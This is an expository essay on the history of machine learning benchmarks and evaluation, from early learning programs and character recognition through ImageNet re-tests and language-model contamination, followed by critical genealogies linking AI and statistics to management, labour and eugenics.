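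Anthony Oettinger, a recent Harvard graduate visiting Cambridge, wrote two learning programs for EDSAC, an early digital computer. The first remembered which shop sold which article. He thought it was limited because it did only what he had told it to do. The second responded to numbers with other numbers, and a person approved or disapproved of each response until the program formed a habit. He added random fluctuations so that it would make mistakes and could pick up new responses, and he made it slowly forget old ones. He preferred the second program because it was more general, meaning it could learn tasks its programmer had not chosen.

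Andrew and Kathleen Booth used the term "machine learning" in a 1953 textbook, more than two years before John McCarthy introduced "artificial intelligence". They proposed ranking intelligence by the capacity for creative work, which included producing ideas that nobody could deduce from known data.

These were serious alternatives to accuracy, but none of them let an outsider tell which of two programs was more original. Oettinger called the final version of his paper "somewhat pessimistic". His program had learned to link some numbers with others. People could disagree about whether that was a small step towards generality or no step at all.

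### As and Os

Mendon-Plasek (2020), in *Mechanized Significance and Machine Learning*, traces these hopes into work on the main practical problem of early pattern recognition, getting machines to read letters and digits. In 1955 Oliver Selfridge and Gerald Dinneen, at the Lincoln Laboratory in Massachusetts, worked on telling a printed A from a printed O. They used labelled examples instead of defining an ideal A. An A was any image that made the machine give the same output as the other images labelled "A", even if no single feature was common to them all. MacKay defended this approach by arguing that a pattern depends on who needs it and for what, but is "not on that account subjective".

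Researchers could not easily tell whose machine read best, because each team used its own set of characters. In the late 1960s, John Munson's group at the Stanford Research Institute wrote a program to read handwritten computer code that correctly classified 80 per cent of the characters from four new writers. Munson warned that such figures depended on how a team had collected, scanned and cleaned up its characters, and on what it counted as success. One team's examples of a letter might even contradict another's. Customers often cared more about cost than about accuracy.

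C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, had suggested a more general yardstick in 1957. He pointed out that a machine that reads a 4 as a 9 may do more harm than one that prints an asterisk. He therefore borrowed the loss function from statistics, a table *L(i, j)* giving the cost of answering *i* when the truth is *j*. For an image *x*, the best answer is the *i* with the lowest expected loss:

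Σⱼ *L(i, j)* P(*j* | *x*)

Suppose a smudged figure on a cheque has a 60 per cent chance of being a 4 and a 40 per cent chance of being a 9. A wrong digit costs $10, and printing an asterisk, which sends the cheque to a clerk, costs $1. The expected loss is $4 for answering "4", $6 for "9" and $1 for the asterisk, so the machine should print the asterisk. A machine built only to get as many digits right as possible would answer "4". Scoring by accuracy amounts to giving every mistake the same cost, so anyone who reports accuracy alone has chosen equal costs, perhaps without noticing.

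Chow's approach was easy to adopt because it left open which features a machine should measure and how it should learn. In 1962 N. Abramson and D. Braverman used it to describe learning from labelled examples. By 1964 researchers called this "supervised" learning and contrasted it with "nonsupervised" learning, in which nobody knows the categories beforehand. Richard Duda and Peter Hart's standard 1973 textbook gave each kind its own chapter.

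Mendon-Plasek argues that the division lasted because it addressed worries about how to compare machines and about what made pattern recognition a discipline with its own conferences and funding. Conference papers of the time show that researchers had both worries. They are weaker evidence that the worries settled the vocabulary, because many engineers ignored the theory until the early 1970s and kept building whatever worked. Unsupervised learning kept something of the older ambition, since the program finds the groups itself. But in supervised learning, which became the standard case, a program could no longer be original by changing the question, and a better way to divide up the alphabet would count as an error.

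### Punch cards by post

Munson complained that scores came from different data, but a remedy already existed. Hardt and Recht's machine learning textbook, *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (2021), traces the first benchmark to Bell Labs. In 1959, Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky scanned the capital letters and ten digits written by each of 50 people and stored the 1,800 images on punch cards.

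Highleyman used the cards to test a method by Woody Bledsoe of Sandia Labs and reported that he could not reproduce Bledsoe's results. Bledsoe asked for the data and received the cards by post. He then trained his program on characters from 40 of the writers and tested it on characters from the other ten, which may have been the first use of a train-test split. The program got about 60 per cent of the characters wrong, which Bledsoe blamed on having too little data.

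Chow tried the same split and got 41.7 per cent wrong. Munson, Duda and Hart later got the error down to 31.7 per cent, while people in an informal test misread 15.7 per cent. Munson distrusted comparisons between different datasets, but because both programs were tested on the same data, he could say that his group's was ten percentage points better than Chow's.

The idea did not catch on. Fewer than twenty copies of the cards may have existed, and Highleyman had left the field by 1963. Researchers had a shared dataset, a training/test split and published scores about 25 years before benchmarks became the norm.

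### The speech contests

The change in the 1980s was mostly in funding. Before then, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, had for decades given large grants to a few leading laboratories and asked for little in return. Senior researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), a history of language technology, remembered this as "patient money". A program impressed people by doing something no machine had done before, and the research community was small enough for everyone to talk about it.

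Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, are more critical of this period. Citing a history commissioned by DARPA, they write that programme managers lacked the expertise to assess the work. Grantees had a tacit rule against embarrassing one another, so managers judged talks partly by how nervous the speaker looked. The founders of artificial intelligence disagreed about what intelligence was and had no agreed way to settle the question. Funding collapsed in the 1980s when commercial systems did not perform as promised.

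Speech recognition had an especially bad reputation. In 1969 John Pierce of Bell Labs had compared its appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. Koch and Peterson credit the remedy to Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget, who proposed in 1985 that teams compete for a grant by transcribing recordings they had not heard before. All of them would have to share their methods. This became known as the Common Task Framework. Another manager, Charles Wayne, ran the first contest in 1987. Hardt and Recht credit the idea to Wayne, and neither account mentions the competing attribution.

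According to Koch and Peterson, the 1987 contest set a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University against a statistical model from the company BBN. Linguists had derided such models as "dumb engineering", but BBN's won narrowly that year and easily the next, when five more teams took part. The measure was crude because it counted every word as equally important, but the results settled a dispute that years of argument had not.

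Some researchers resented the tests, and one compared them to being back in first grade. The speech researcher Ken Church, whom Hardt and Recht quote, recalled that people who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour. He also said DARPA benefited, because Wayne's programme was "glamour-and-deceit-proof" and managers could show sponsors a graph of progress.

The programme also produced TIMIT, which Hardt and Recht call arguably the first machine learning benchmark dataset, apparently not counting Highleyman's cards. It holds about five hours of speech, ten sentences from each of 630 people. Most of them worked for Texas Instruments, 70 per cent were men, and 578 were listed as white. The makers also taped a few speakers with foreign accents or speech and hearing difficulties but left those recordings off the published disc. A score on TIMIT therefore measured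 how well a program transcribed this particular group, which readers could not tell from a graph of rising scores.

### More of the same

Benchmarks spread beyond speech partly because they were convenient. In 1987 David Aha, a doctoral student at Irvine, put online the datasets he had collected for his own work. The collection became the UCI repository, which later released the Adult dataset. Researchers liked being able to compare a new method with published results. By 1995 some were complaining, and at a workshop that year Lorenza Saitta said that the repository let people publish dull papers about small variations on known methods.

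MNIST, a set of handwritten digits released in the 1990s, shows how the split between training and test data came to mean two samples from the same mixture. Its makers started from two collections held by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Originally, the training digits came from Census Bureau employees and the test digits from high-school students, so a program had to learn from one group's handwriting and read the other's. MNIST's makers mixed the two groups before splitting the digits again, so that both the training and test sets included digits from employees and students.

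This made the test cleaner, and it matches the textbook idea of generalisation, which is success on fresh data from the same source. But a post office or a bank has to read handwriting from new kinds of writers, and the older arrangement came closer to testing for that. Hardt and Recht report that the exact procedure used to create MNIST was lost until researchers reconstructed it by matching images. By then, more than 30,000 papers had cited the dataset.

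### A single crop

Koch and Peterson make the most thorough case that benchmarking narrowed the field. They interviewed 45 people, worked in archives and counted the methods named in 90,000 papers from 1993 to 2018. They argue that most sciences judge work slowly and by several standards, including accuracy, simplicity, explanation and efficiency. In their account, benchmarking reduced these standards to accuracy on tasks that funders had picked.

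For about 25 years, researchers used other standards alongside scores on shared test data. The first editor of the field's main journal asked for theoretical and psychological evaluation too. Papers often included a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples, so an author could get credit for a program that learned from little data. Several families of methods did about equally well, and each had its own strengths; decision trees, for instance, were easy to explain.

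In 2012, the Toronto team's neural network won the ImageNet contest by more than ten points. Its design was close to one from 1989, but it was about 6,000 times larger and ran on graphics chips. Larger networks kept raising scores, so anyone who needed a record score to publish had good reason to enlarge the current leading model. Companies had the most data and computers, so they gained influence over what the field studied. Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture, by analogy with a farm that grows one productive crop. They list its drawbacks as models that nobody can explain, heavy use of electricity, and datasets too large for anyone to check for privacy violations or stereotypes.

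With Denton, Hanna and Jacob Foster, Koch had already studied how researchers on each task spread their work across datasets. As AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022) explains, they plotted the Gini coefficient over time. This is 0 if every dataset gets equal use, and close to 1 if almost everybody uses the same one. Some concentration is necessary, since teams can only compare results if they use the same benchmark. Who makes the benchmarks matters more than how concentrated their use is, and Koch and Peterson cite the study as finding that companies and elite universities produce most of the benchmarks in use across the field.

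The word "monoculture" overstates what the count of papers shows. After 2013, work on the older methods stayed roughly level while work on neural networks grew rapidly, so the older methods' share fell. Benchmarking alone cannot explain the shift, because it had coexisted with a variety of methods since 1987. Koch and Peterson accept this and add computing power and corporate money to the explanation. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later paper that gives a similar history, describes a "symbiosis" in which benchmarks reward the accuracy that large networks deliver, and the networks are so opaque that reviewers have little else to judge them by.

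The charge that benchmarking is inherently conservative is harder to accept. Benchmarking helped a statistical method that linguists looked down on in 1987, and neural networks in 2012, after they had been out of fashion for a decade. A committee of respected experts might well have rejected both. Benchmarks seem to favor methods that already score well, even unpopular ones, over methods that need several years of work first.

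Koch and Peterson say no one can answer whether the field would have done better otherwise. They grant that AI made its most dramatic progress after the field gave up choosing its own problems.

### "The mistake that made machine learning"

Hardt defends benchmarks in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He lists the usual criticisms, including narrow goals, gaming, bias and exploited annotators, and accepts them ("All of this is true"). But he argues that if progress in AI is real, benchmarks must in some sense have worked, because the field advanced by climbing leaderboards.

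This history is a vindicatory genealogy because it shows that benchmarks met a real need. Before benchmarks, a sponsor could not tell a real advance from a good demonstration, and a researcher in one laboratory could not easily check a claim from another. With benchmarks, a stranger could download the data, run the program and check the result. Hardt and Recht add that a shared dataset defined the problem and the form a solution should take, so one team could build on another's code. The statistician David Donoho has also argued that shared tests made progress cumulative and checkable.

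Hardt's vindication of the practice is unusual because he thinks it should have failed. Statisticians recommend keeping test data in a vault and using it once. Machine learning researchers put theirs on the internet and used it thousands of times, adjusting their models after each score. Duda and Hart had warned against this in 1973, calling it "training on the testing data".

Suppose 100 programs label the crockery team's 200 test photographs by coin toss. Someone then keeps only the programs that scored above 50 per cent and labels each photograph by their majority vote. The vote will be right on roughly 65 per cent of the test photographs, but on only about half of any new ones.

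Hardt and Recht put this in general terms. If researchers fix *k* models in advance and score them all on *n* fresh examples, the error in the measured accuracies is at most about √(log *k* / *n*). If they choose each model after seeing the earlier scores, the error can reach about √(*k* / *n*). For 1,000 models and 10,000 examples, leaving out constant factors, that is 3 percentage points in the first case and 32 in the second. By the second estimate, most of the measured progress from years of competition on ImageNet could have come from overfitting to the test data.

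### ImageNet, rebuilt

In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) made a new test set for CIFAR-10, a popular set of tiny pictures in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. They matched the new pictures to the originals as closely as possible, but accuracy still dropped by 4 to 10 per cent for a broad range of models.

Recht's team then extended the work to the ImageNet contest in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They collected and labelled new photographs by repeating the process ImageNet's makers had used, and ran existing models on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 per cent on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 per cent in an enlarged CIFAR-10 experiment, but the models kept almost exactly the same order. When the team plotted new accuracy against old, the points lay close to a straight line with a slope of 1.1 for ImageNet and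 1.7 for CIFAR-10. A model that led by five points on the old ImageNet test therefore tended to lead by about five and a half on the new one.

If the drop had come from training on the testing data, the newest models' scores should have fallen most, since their designers had seen the most test scores. Instead, their leads over older models grew. Recht's team concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder and that the models performed poorly even with that small increase in difficulty. This is plausible, since annotators' votes had decided which photographs were clear enough to include, and a small change in how people vote could let in more of the less clear ones.

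Hardt and Recht offer two partial explanations for why the damage was so mild. First, researchers' models resemble one another more than random guesses would and tend to get the same easy examples right, so there are far fewer distinct attempts than the theory allows for. Second, researchers mostly publish only clear improvements on the record, so small lucky gains have less influence on what others do next.

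Later work with a dataset called ImageNot strengthened the result. Hardt describes how researchers filled it with noisy material from the web to make it as unlike ImageNet as possible in everything but size. When they trained the main designs of the ImageNet years on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. He concludes that the rankings are the reliable part of a benchmark's results. Accuracy figures don't carry over even to a very similar dataset, so a hospital or a bank should not expect a program to do as well on its own data as it did in the published test.

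This evidence refutes the suspicion that the progress was fake, but it does little to answer Koch and Peterson, who never doubted the progress. They object that researchers neglected other methods, and a new test set can only rank models that somebody has built. It also ranks them by accuracy again, which is the standard in dispute.

The rebuilt test also used the same label scheme. Of the contest's 1,000 categories, 118 are dog breeds. Hardt and Recht say that nobody is entirely sure how the organisers chose the list, though many researchers at the time wanted to work on classes that look alike. If models kept the same ranking on new dog photographs, that would not show that distinguishing breeds was worth a decade of work. ImageNot is better evidence on this point, because it suggests that the same models would have won with a different choice of pictures.

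### When the test is on the internet

Benchmarks also become less useful as methods improve. The best programs now read all but a few illegible MNIST digits, so researchers can no longer use the dataset to tell a good method from a better one. For image classifiers, a harder dataset solved this problem. Hardt argues that language models, which learn by predicting text and can attempt almost any task, have created problems that a harder dataset will not solve.

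Developers train large language models on much of the internet, and nobody outside the company knows how much of that material resembles the test. A weaker model may score higher because it was trained on more material like the test. Researchers can correct for this by training every model on the same test-like material before testing, which restores some of the control that a fixed training set used to provide.

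Combining many tests into one ranking creates another problem. Suppose a benchmark orders models by their average place on three tests. Model A comes first on two of them and second on the third, and model B does the reverse, so A leads. Then two weak models enter, finishing last on the first two tests but placing between B and A on the third. A's places are now 1, 1 and 4, an average of 2, while B's are 2, 2 and 1, an average of 1.67. B takes the lead although neither A nor B has changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular benchmarks can reorder the top contenders in this way, and that the risk grows as the tests become more varied. The best argument for benchmarks is that rankings were stable in the ImageNet years, but that stability does not extend to these combined tests.

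The last problem is a shortage of people who can mark the answers. As models become better than human evaluators, developers use other models as judges, but these judges give higher scores to output like their own. Statisticians can correct this bias with a small number of human labels. But when the model being tested is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

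*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) examines what benchmark scores measure, using validity theory, the study of whether a test supports the conclusions people draw from it. A high score on MMLU, a well-known language benchmark, shows that a model can answer most of its 14,042 multiple-choice questions, but concluding that the model has a graduate's knowledge requires a further argument. The rebuilt ImageNet test could not have supplied that argument, because it checked only whether a result would repeat, not what it meant.

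*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes a closed cycle in which the people who decide how to evaluate AI also build the systems and profit from their adoption. It argues that more reliable benchmarks would leave this arrangement in place. The arrangement is newer than benchmarking. In the speech programme of the 1980s, DARPA chose the tasks and NIST prepared the data, while university and company laboratories competed. DARPA had military interests, but it was not selling speech recognisers. Church, who had praised Wayne's programme and later ran a research group at the Chinese technology company Baidu, told Koch and Peterson that "NIST no longer matters."

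## What longer histories are told of intelligence and of the statistics behind machine learning?

The histories described so far each start with a particular term, dataset or test. Other historians go further back and ask where the field got its idea of intelligence and its statistical methods. They have traced these to business administration, factories, and eugenics, a movement that wanted to improve the human population by controlling who had children.

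A long history is harder to prove than a short one. Ding and colleagues could match the Adult dataset to a survey column by column, but a historian covering a century or two can easily find resemblances and still struggle to show that one thing led to another. To show this, the historian has to find something that carried over from the earlier period to the later one, such as a formula that people went on using, a category, an institution or an aim.

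### Before Dartmouth

*Histories of Artificial Intelligence: A Genealogy of Power*, a 2023 volume of the British Society for the History of Science's journal *BJHS Themes*, disputes the two usual accounts of how AI began. One starts with Alan Turing in 1950, and the other with a workshop at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956, for which John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence". The volume's introduction, *An introduction to the history of AI*, takes its method from Foucault. It examines which histories explain why people group so many different techniques under one name, rather than looking for AI's origin.

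Its answer is management, since contributors who worked on different countries and periods returned to managerial techniques more often than the volume's organisers had expected. One article links Aadhaar, the biometric identity system that India launched in 2010, to statistical work on populations that P. C. Mahalanobis began in the 1920s. Another connects a system for predicting teenage pregnancy, which the Argentine province of Salta developed with Microsoft in the 2010s, to worries about underpopulation that go back to the nineteenth century.

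The proposed channel in these cases is the state, which kept counting and classifying people with newer tools. That is plausible for an identity system. But the introduction places AI in a "Management Age" that started in the 1500s, and a period that long also includes payrolls and railway timetables. It supports the early date with etymology rather than genealogy, noting that the verb "manage" appeared in the mid-sixteenth century.

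The volume's Soviet articles are more useful because they show that people could have drawn the boundaries of AI differently. Official Soviet philosophy ruled out strong claims that machines might reach human intelligence. Soviet researchers studied how people and machines could work together, and from the 1970s Dmitry Pospelov redefined "AI" to cover that work. Americans called much the same work "human–computer interaction" and made it a separate discipline.

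An article in Communications of the ACM argues more narrowly that the history of AI, strictly interpreted, begins in 1955, when the term first appeared in McCarthy's workshop proposal. The term does date from 1955, but by then Oettinger had written his learning programs and the Booths had used "machine learning" in a textbook.

### From the office to the theorem

In *Animo nullius*, one of the volume's articles, Penn (2023) argues that the founders of AI talked about brains but took much of their theory from organisations and markets. His best evidence concerns Herbert Simon, whose book *Administrative Behavior* (1947) analysed what organisations do as a series of decisions. Simon worked on the Logic Theory Machine with Allen Newell and Clifford Shaw in 1955 and 1956 at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with close ties to the American military. The program proved 38 theorems from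 *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics.

According to Penn, they took several of the program's main ideas from Simon's book. One was means–ends analysis, in which you compare where you are with where you want to be, pick out a difference, and look for a step that would reduce it. A manager whose delivery is late because there is no driver looks for a driver. Similarly, a program can look for a rule that removes a difference between its formula and the one it has to prove.

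This link is well documented, since Simon worked in both fields. He and Newell publicised it in a 1957 lecture, where they called their work the next advance in operations research, the mathematical study of how to run organisations, and credited the economist Adam Smith as the true inventor of the computer.

This shows less than Penn suggests. He writes that Simon's theory assumed an organisation with one unchanging motive, to maximise profit. But a program that proves theorems has no profit to maximise, so the procedure evidently worked without that motive. Nietzsche likewise distinguished the procedure of punishment from its purposes.

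Penn's second case is Frank Rosenblatt, who invented the perceptron, an early neural network, in 1957. Penn says Rosenblatt modelled the mind on the decentralised markets described by the economist Friedrich Hayek. But Hayek had also published a book about the mind, *The Sensory Order* (1952), which treats the nervous system as a network that classifies what we perceive. If Rosenblatt used that book, he borrowed Hayek's psychology rather than his economics. Penn's article quotes nothing by Rosenblatt that would settle which he used.

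Penn's doctoral thesis, *Inventing Intelligence* (2020), also traces McCarthy's ideas to programming techniques and teaching, and Marvin Minsky's to cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. So at most two of the four founders drew ideas from organisations and markets.

Penn's evidence about money is stronger. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the Dartmouth workshop, though it gave only $7,500 of the $13,500 requested. Robert Morison, who approved the grant, called it a "modest gamble" and urged the organisers to invite psychologists to keep them from speculating too wildly about the brain. No psychologists took part. Seven of the roughly twenty core participants had ties to IBM, which also paid for the computing centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology where McCarthy later worked. These facts show who made the research possible, but not that the sponsors shaped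 its theories, about which Morison plainly had doubts.

The title *Animo nullius*, "no persons' mind", refers to *terra nullius*, the doctrine by which European empires treated inhabited land as if nobody owned it. Penn suggests that technology companies now use the prestige of "intelligence" to justify taking what people have written. He cites OpenAI's 2023 reply to writers who had sued it for copying their books. In it, the company described its software's abilities as a scientific advance in AI. Penn calls his parallels with colonialism "conjectural".

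### Clerks and machines

Pasquinelli (2023), in *The Eye of the Master*, traces AI to the division of labour. Under his "labour theory of automation", inventors design machines by copying the way people have already split up a job. His example is Gaspard de Prony, who had to produce enormous tables of logarithms for revolutionary France. De Prony applied Adam Smith's division of labour to arithmetic by splitting the work among three groups of clerks.

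Tables suit this treatment because most of the work can be reduced to addition. The squares 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16 differ by 1, 3, 5 and 7, and these differences always grow by 2. A clerk who doesn't know what a square is can therefore continue the table by adding 2 to 7 to get 9, then adding 9 to 16 to get 25. Charles Babbage designed his Difference Engine to do such additions mechanically, and he discussed de Prony's scheme in his 1832 book on manufacturing. Pasquinelli's theory is well supported in this case, because a procedure passed from clerks to a machine.

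Pasquinelli then extends the theory to neural networks, but his most interesting material there concerns psychological testing. In 1953 Rosenblatt, then a doctoral student, gave 200 Cornell students a questionnaire about their childhoods and looked for groups of people with similar answers. Pasquinelli credits Penn with finding this. Rosenblatt also built a machine for the calculations, which solved in two seconds a problem that took 15 minutes on a desk calculator.

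Each student's answers made a row of numbers, and a row of numbers can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each question. Students who gave similar answers are then close together. The perceptron treated pictures in the same way. An image of 20 by 20 pixels became 400 numbers, *x*₁ to *x*₄₀₀, and the machine sorted it by checking whether a weighted sum exceeded a threshold *t*:

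*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₄₀₀*x*₄₀₀ > *t*

Training adjusted the weights until the points for one kind of picture lay on one side of the boundary and the rest on the other.

Pasquinelli infers that Rosenblatt noticed the likeness between the two kinds of data and applied the technique from one to the other. This is likely, since Rosenblatt finished his doctorate in 1956 and published his first paper on the perceptron a year later. But Pasquinelli writes only that it "probably" happened, and by then treating a list of numbers as a point in space was ordinary mathematics.

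If he is right, the perceptron came partly from personality tests. That isn't quite what his theory predicts, because nobody had divided the job of looking at a picture into 400 small tasks for a machine to copy. Rosenblatt's calculating machine fits the theory well, because it did sums that psychology laboratories usually gave to human "computers", many of them women.

Kohlbry (2024), in *Marc Kohlbry reviews The Eye of the Master*, similarly objects that the chapter on Rosenblatt does not concretely explain how relations between workers and employers drive the design of technology. Pasquinelli, in *Beyond the Schism of Value Form and Labor Form in AI Studies*, replies that Kohlbry has reversed the book's politics and wants fieldwork that was never promised. He also criticises earlier Marxists for deriving science from the economy by analogy, which he thinks is acceptable for forming a hypothesis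 but usually not for building a thesis. By that standard, Pasquinelli has adequately supported his argument about Babbage but not yet his argument about the perceptron.

### Galton's regression

Francis Galton developed correlation and regression, two basic statistical tools of data science, in the 1880s, around the time he was founding the modern eugenics movement. His protégé Karl Pearson, who held the Galton Chair of Eugenics at University College London, popularized correlation.

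Clayton (2024), in *The "Correlation" Between Statistics and Eugenics*, explains how Galton arrived at correlation. Galton wanted gifted people to have more children, but he found that exceptional parents tend to have less exceptional children. At first he thought the influence of remote ancestors pulled each child back towards the average. Then he noticed that exceptional children also tend to have less exceptional parents. The same pattern appeared even within one body, since very tall people have long fingers, but their fingers are not as far above average as their height. Ancestors could not explain that, so Galton dropped the theory and measured how two quantities vary together.

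The algebra shows why he had to. Measure the heights of parents (*x*) and children (*y*) from their averages, in units of standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. The correlation *r* is the average of *xy*. If we predict a child's height as *bx*, the average squared error is

1 − 2*br* + *b*²

which is smallest when *b* = *r*. Suppose *r* is 0.5. Parents two units above average will then have children one unit above average, typically, and children two units above average will have parents one unit above. Swapping *x* and *y* changes nothing, so the formula cannot tell us which caused the other, or whether either did.

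Statistics owes a good deal to eugenics. Galton came to the problem through his interest in breeding, and the eugenics movement gave the subject a professorship, a laboratory and journals, including the *Annals of Eugenics*. But the eugenic aim did not determine the result, since regression to the mean suggested that breeding a race of geniuses would be harder than eugenicists hoped. Part of the method also came from outside eugenics. The French mathematician Adrien-Marie Legendre published the technique of minimising squared errors in 1805, in a work on the orbits of comets. Clayton also points out that an army could properly use correlation to guess a recruit's hat size from his height.

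Clayton goes further and claims that correlation is easy to mistake for causation "because it was made that way intentionally". He shows convincingly that the eugenicists exploited the confusion. Pearson insisted that science should describe, not explain. Yet in 1904, after finding that teachers' ratings of siblings' characters were correlated about as strongly as siblings' heights, he concluded that character was inherited and called for changes in the relative fertility of "the good and the bad stocks". Siblings also share a home, and the correlation could not rule that out as a cause.

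Ronald Fisher, Pearson's successor, found that women with many children tended to have mothers with many children, and he took this as proof that fertility was hereditary. To account for upbringing, he guessed that daughters would copy their mothers about as often as they rebelled against them.

This is evidence that people misused the measure, but not evidence of how anyone designed it. By Clayton's own account, Galton arrived at correlation by giving up a causal theory. Pearson and Fisher then had to add causal theories of their own because the correlations alone did not justify their policies.

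### Chicago's heat list

In *How to Destroy the World, One Solution at a Time*, the introduction to *Discriminating Data*, Chun (2021) calls for displacing the "eugenic and segregationist defaults" of present-day networks. Galloway's review of the book, *Big Bro*, quotes her statement that British eugenicists developed correlation and linear regression, and her complaint that correlation works by making the future coincide with "a highly curated past". Chun therefore claims that both the formulas and the habit of predicting people's lives from old records have carried over from eugenics.

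The formulas certainly have. One of Chun's main examples of the habit is the "heat list", the Chicago police's attempt to identify the 420 people in the city most likely to murder or be murdered. An arrest alongside someone who later became a gun victim counted against a person, however long ago it was. Robert McDaniel, who had one conviction for a minor offence, got on the list because someone had shot a childhood friend he had once been arrested with over marijuana. Police officers came to his home to warn him, and he was afraid that his neighbours would take him for an informer. RAND researchers found that the list did not reduce homicides, but that the people on it became nearly three times more likely to be arrested for a shooting.

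The list did not use race as a category. Chun explains that it didn't need to, because the research behind it covered two mostly African American communities, and in a city as segregated as Chicago, where people live strongly affects whom they are arrested with. This explanation is good and does not depend on Galton. The harm came through the arrest records and what the police did with them. A detective who drew up a list from the same records by rule of thumb might well have done as much damage.

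The Chicago police's predictions do resemble those of Pearson, who claimed to predict people's diseases and their children's failings from a few facts about them. But Chun does not show that anyone in Chicago got the idea from him. Their aims also differed. The police hoped that a warning would change what happened next, whereas Pearson thought it useless to improve people's circumstances and wanted to control who had children. *The Banality of Big Data*, another review, says that data analytics "replicates" eugenic discourse, which blurs the difference between resembling that discourse and descending from it.

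Galloway reads Chun as a pessimist who thinks that correlation will "necessarily erase and exclude" people without power. If that reading is right, her practical advice conflicts with her theory. She proposes using existing AI systems to diagnose inequality by treating a discriminatory prediction as evidence of past discrimination. She also reports that statistical analysis of police stop-and-frisk records revealed racial discrimination. Both uses depend on finding patterns in old records.

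### General intelligence

Psychologists of the early twentieth century used correlation to define intelligence itself. Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He explained this by a general intelligence, *g*, which contributes to every test, plus an ability *s* specific to each one. A person's score on test *j* is then

*x*ⱼ = *a*ⱼ*g* + *s*ⱼ

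where *a*ⱼ is the weight of general intelligence in that test. If the specific abilities are unrelated and all quantities are in standard units, the correlation between tests *i* and *j* is *a*ᵢ*a*ⱼ. Such correlations fit Spearman's theory but do not prove it, and Louis Thurstone later proposed up to seven separate abilities instead.

Employers and officials could use IQ scores to rank people. The American psychologist Lewis Terman wrote in 1919 that an IQ of 75 or below ordinarily belonged to unskilled labourers. Pasquinelli argues that AI continues this kind of ranking.

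Many AI companies now say that they aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The proposed link from Spearman to this goal is the category of intelligence, but the evidence for it is thin. Penn shows that the choice of the word "intelligence" was not inevitable. Claude Shannon rejected it when he and McCarthy were editing a book together, and Simon and Newell preferred "complex information processing". But neither Penn's nor Pasquinelli's account shows that McCarthy took the word from intelligence testing.

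Spearman's *g* also differs from generality in a machine. It describes differences between people, so if everyone had the same scores, there would be no correlations for it to explain. A machine is general if it can do many kinds of task, even if there is no other machine to compare it with.

Gebru and Torres mainly trace a different link to the past, through aims. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they argue that the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI are rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and that racism, ableism and other eugenic attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build it. "TESCREAL" stands for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, they coined the acronym while Torres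 was curating a series of articles on eugenics subtitled "New Names, Old Ideas".

Transhumanism, the movement to improve human beings through technology, has a documented link to eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in 1957 and became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. But this link covers only one of the seven movements, and a company may pursue AGI simply because it expects to make money. Huxley's career also doesn't show whether people in the field hold racist views today.

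Ozy Brennan, writing in the magazine *Asterisk* in 2024, objected that Gebru and Torres treat several different philosophies as a single movement. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh had called the idea a conspiracy theory the year before. Brennan's objection is fair, because members of these movements disagree about a great deal, including whether anyone should build AGI. But movements that disagree may still share an origin, so the objection doesn't refute the history.

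Gebru and Torres recommend that researchers work on defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols, instead of trying to build a system that does everything. This advice does not depend on the history of eugenics. Engineers can test whether a program reads X-rays correctly, but it is much harder to say what tests would be enough for a system with no particular task.

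## Can the origin of a category be a reason to doubt it?

Galton's interest in breeding is no reason to doubt a regression line, because anyone can check the algebra without knowing who worked it out. People who use a list of six emotions or a category such as "snob" have no algebra to check and rely on somebody's past decision, so the history of that decision seems to matter more. Philosophers have argued since at least the 1930s about whether it should.

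### The genetic fallacy

Suppose someone slips a hallucinogen into your coffee, and it makes you believe that a plane is flying overhead. The drug gives you no good reason to believe this, but there may still be a plane. Ratcliffe (2025) uses this example in *Out of the Fly-Bottle* to explain the genetic fallacy, the mistake of inferring from a claim's origin alone that it is true or false.

Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel introduced the term "genetic fallacy" in a 1934 logic textbook. As Srinivasan explains in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* (2019), they had two mistakes in mind. People who tell stories about an original social contract tend to assume that whatever is logically simplest came first in time. Critics are more likely to make the opposite mistake of letting the history of a science or an institution "take the place of a logical analysis of its structure".

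At about the same time, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach separated how someone arrived at a theory (the context of discovery) from whether the theory is justified (the context of justification). He was writing in Istanbul in 1933, after losing his post in Berlin. Srinivasan thinks he wanted to answer the Nazis, who condemned theories, including his, for their "Jewish origin". Queloz (2022), in *Genealogy, Evaluation, and Engineering*, traces the distinction back to Kant, who separated questions about a thing's origin from questions about the evidence for it. Srinivasan points out that if Reichenbach was right, this history has no bearing on whether his distinction is sound.

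Ratcliffe describes two ways round the objection. A critic can claim only that the drug removes your reason for believing in the plane. Or the critic can point out that a belief's causes sometimes justify it. If you believe in the plane because its engines shook the air and the air shook your eardrums, that history connects your belief to the plane.

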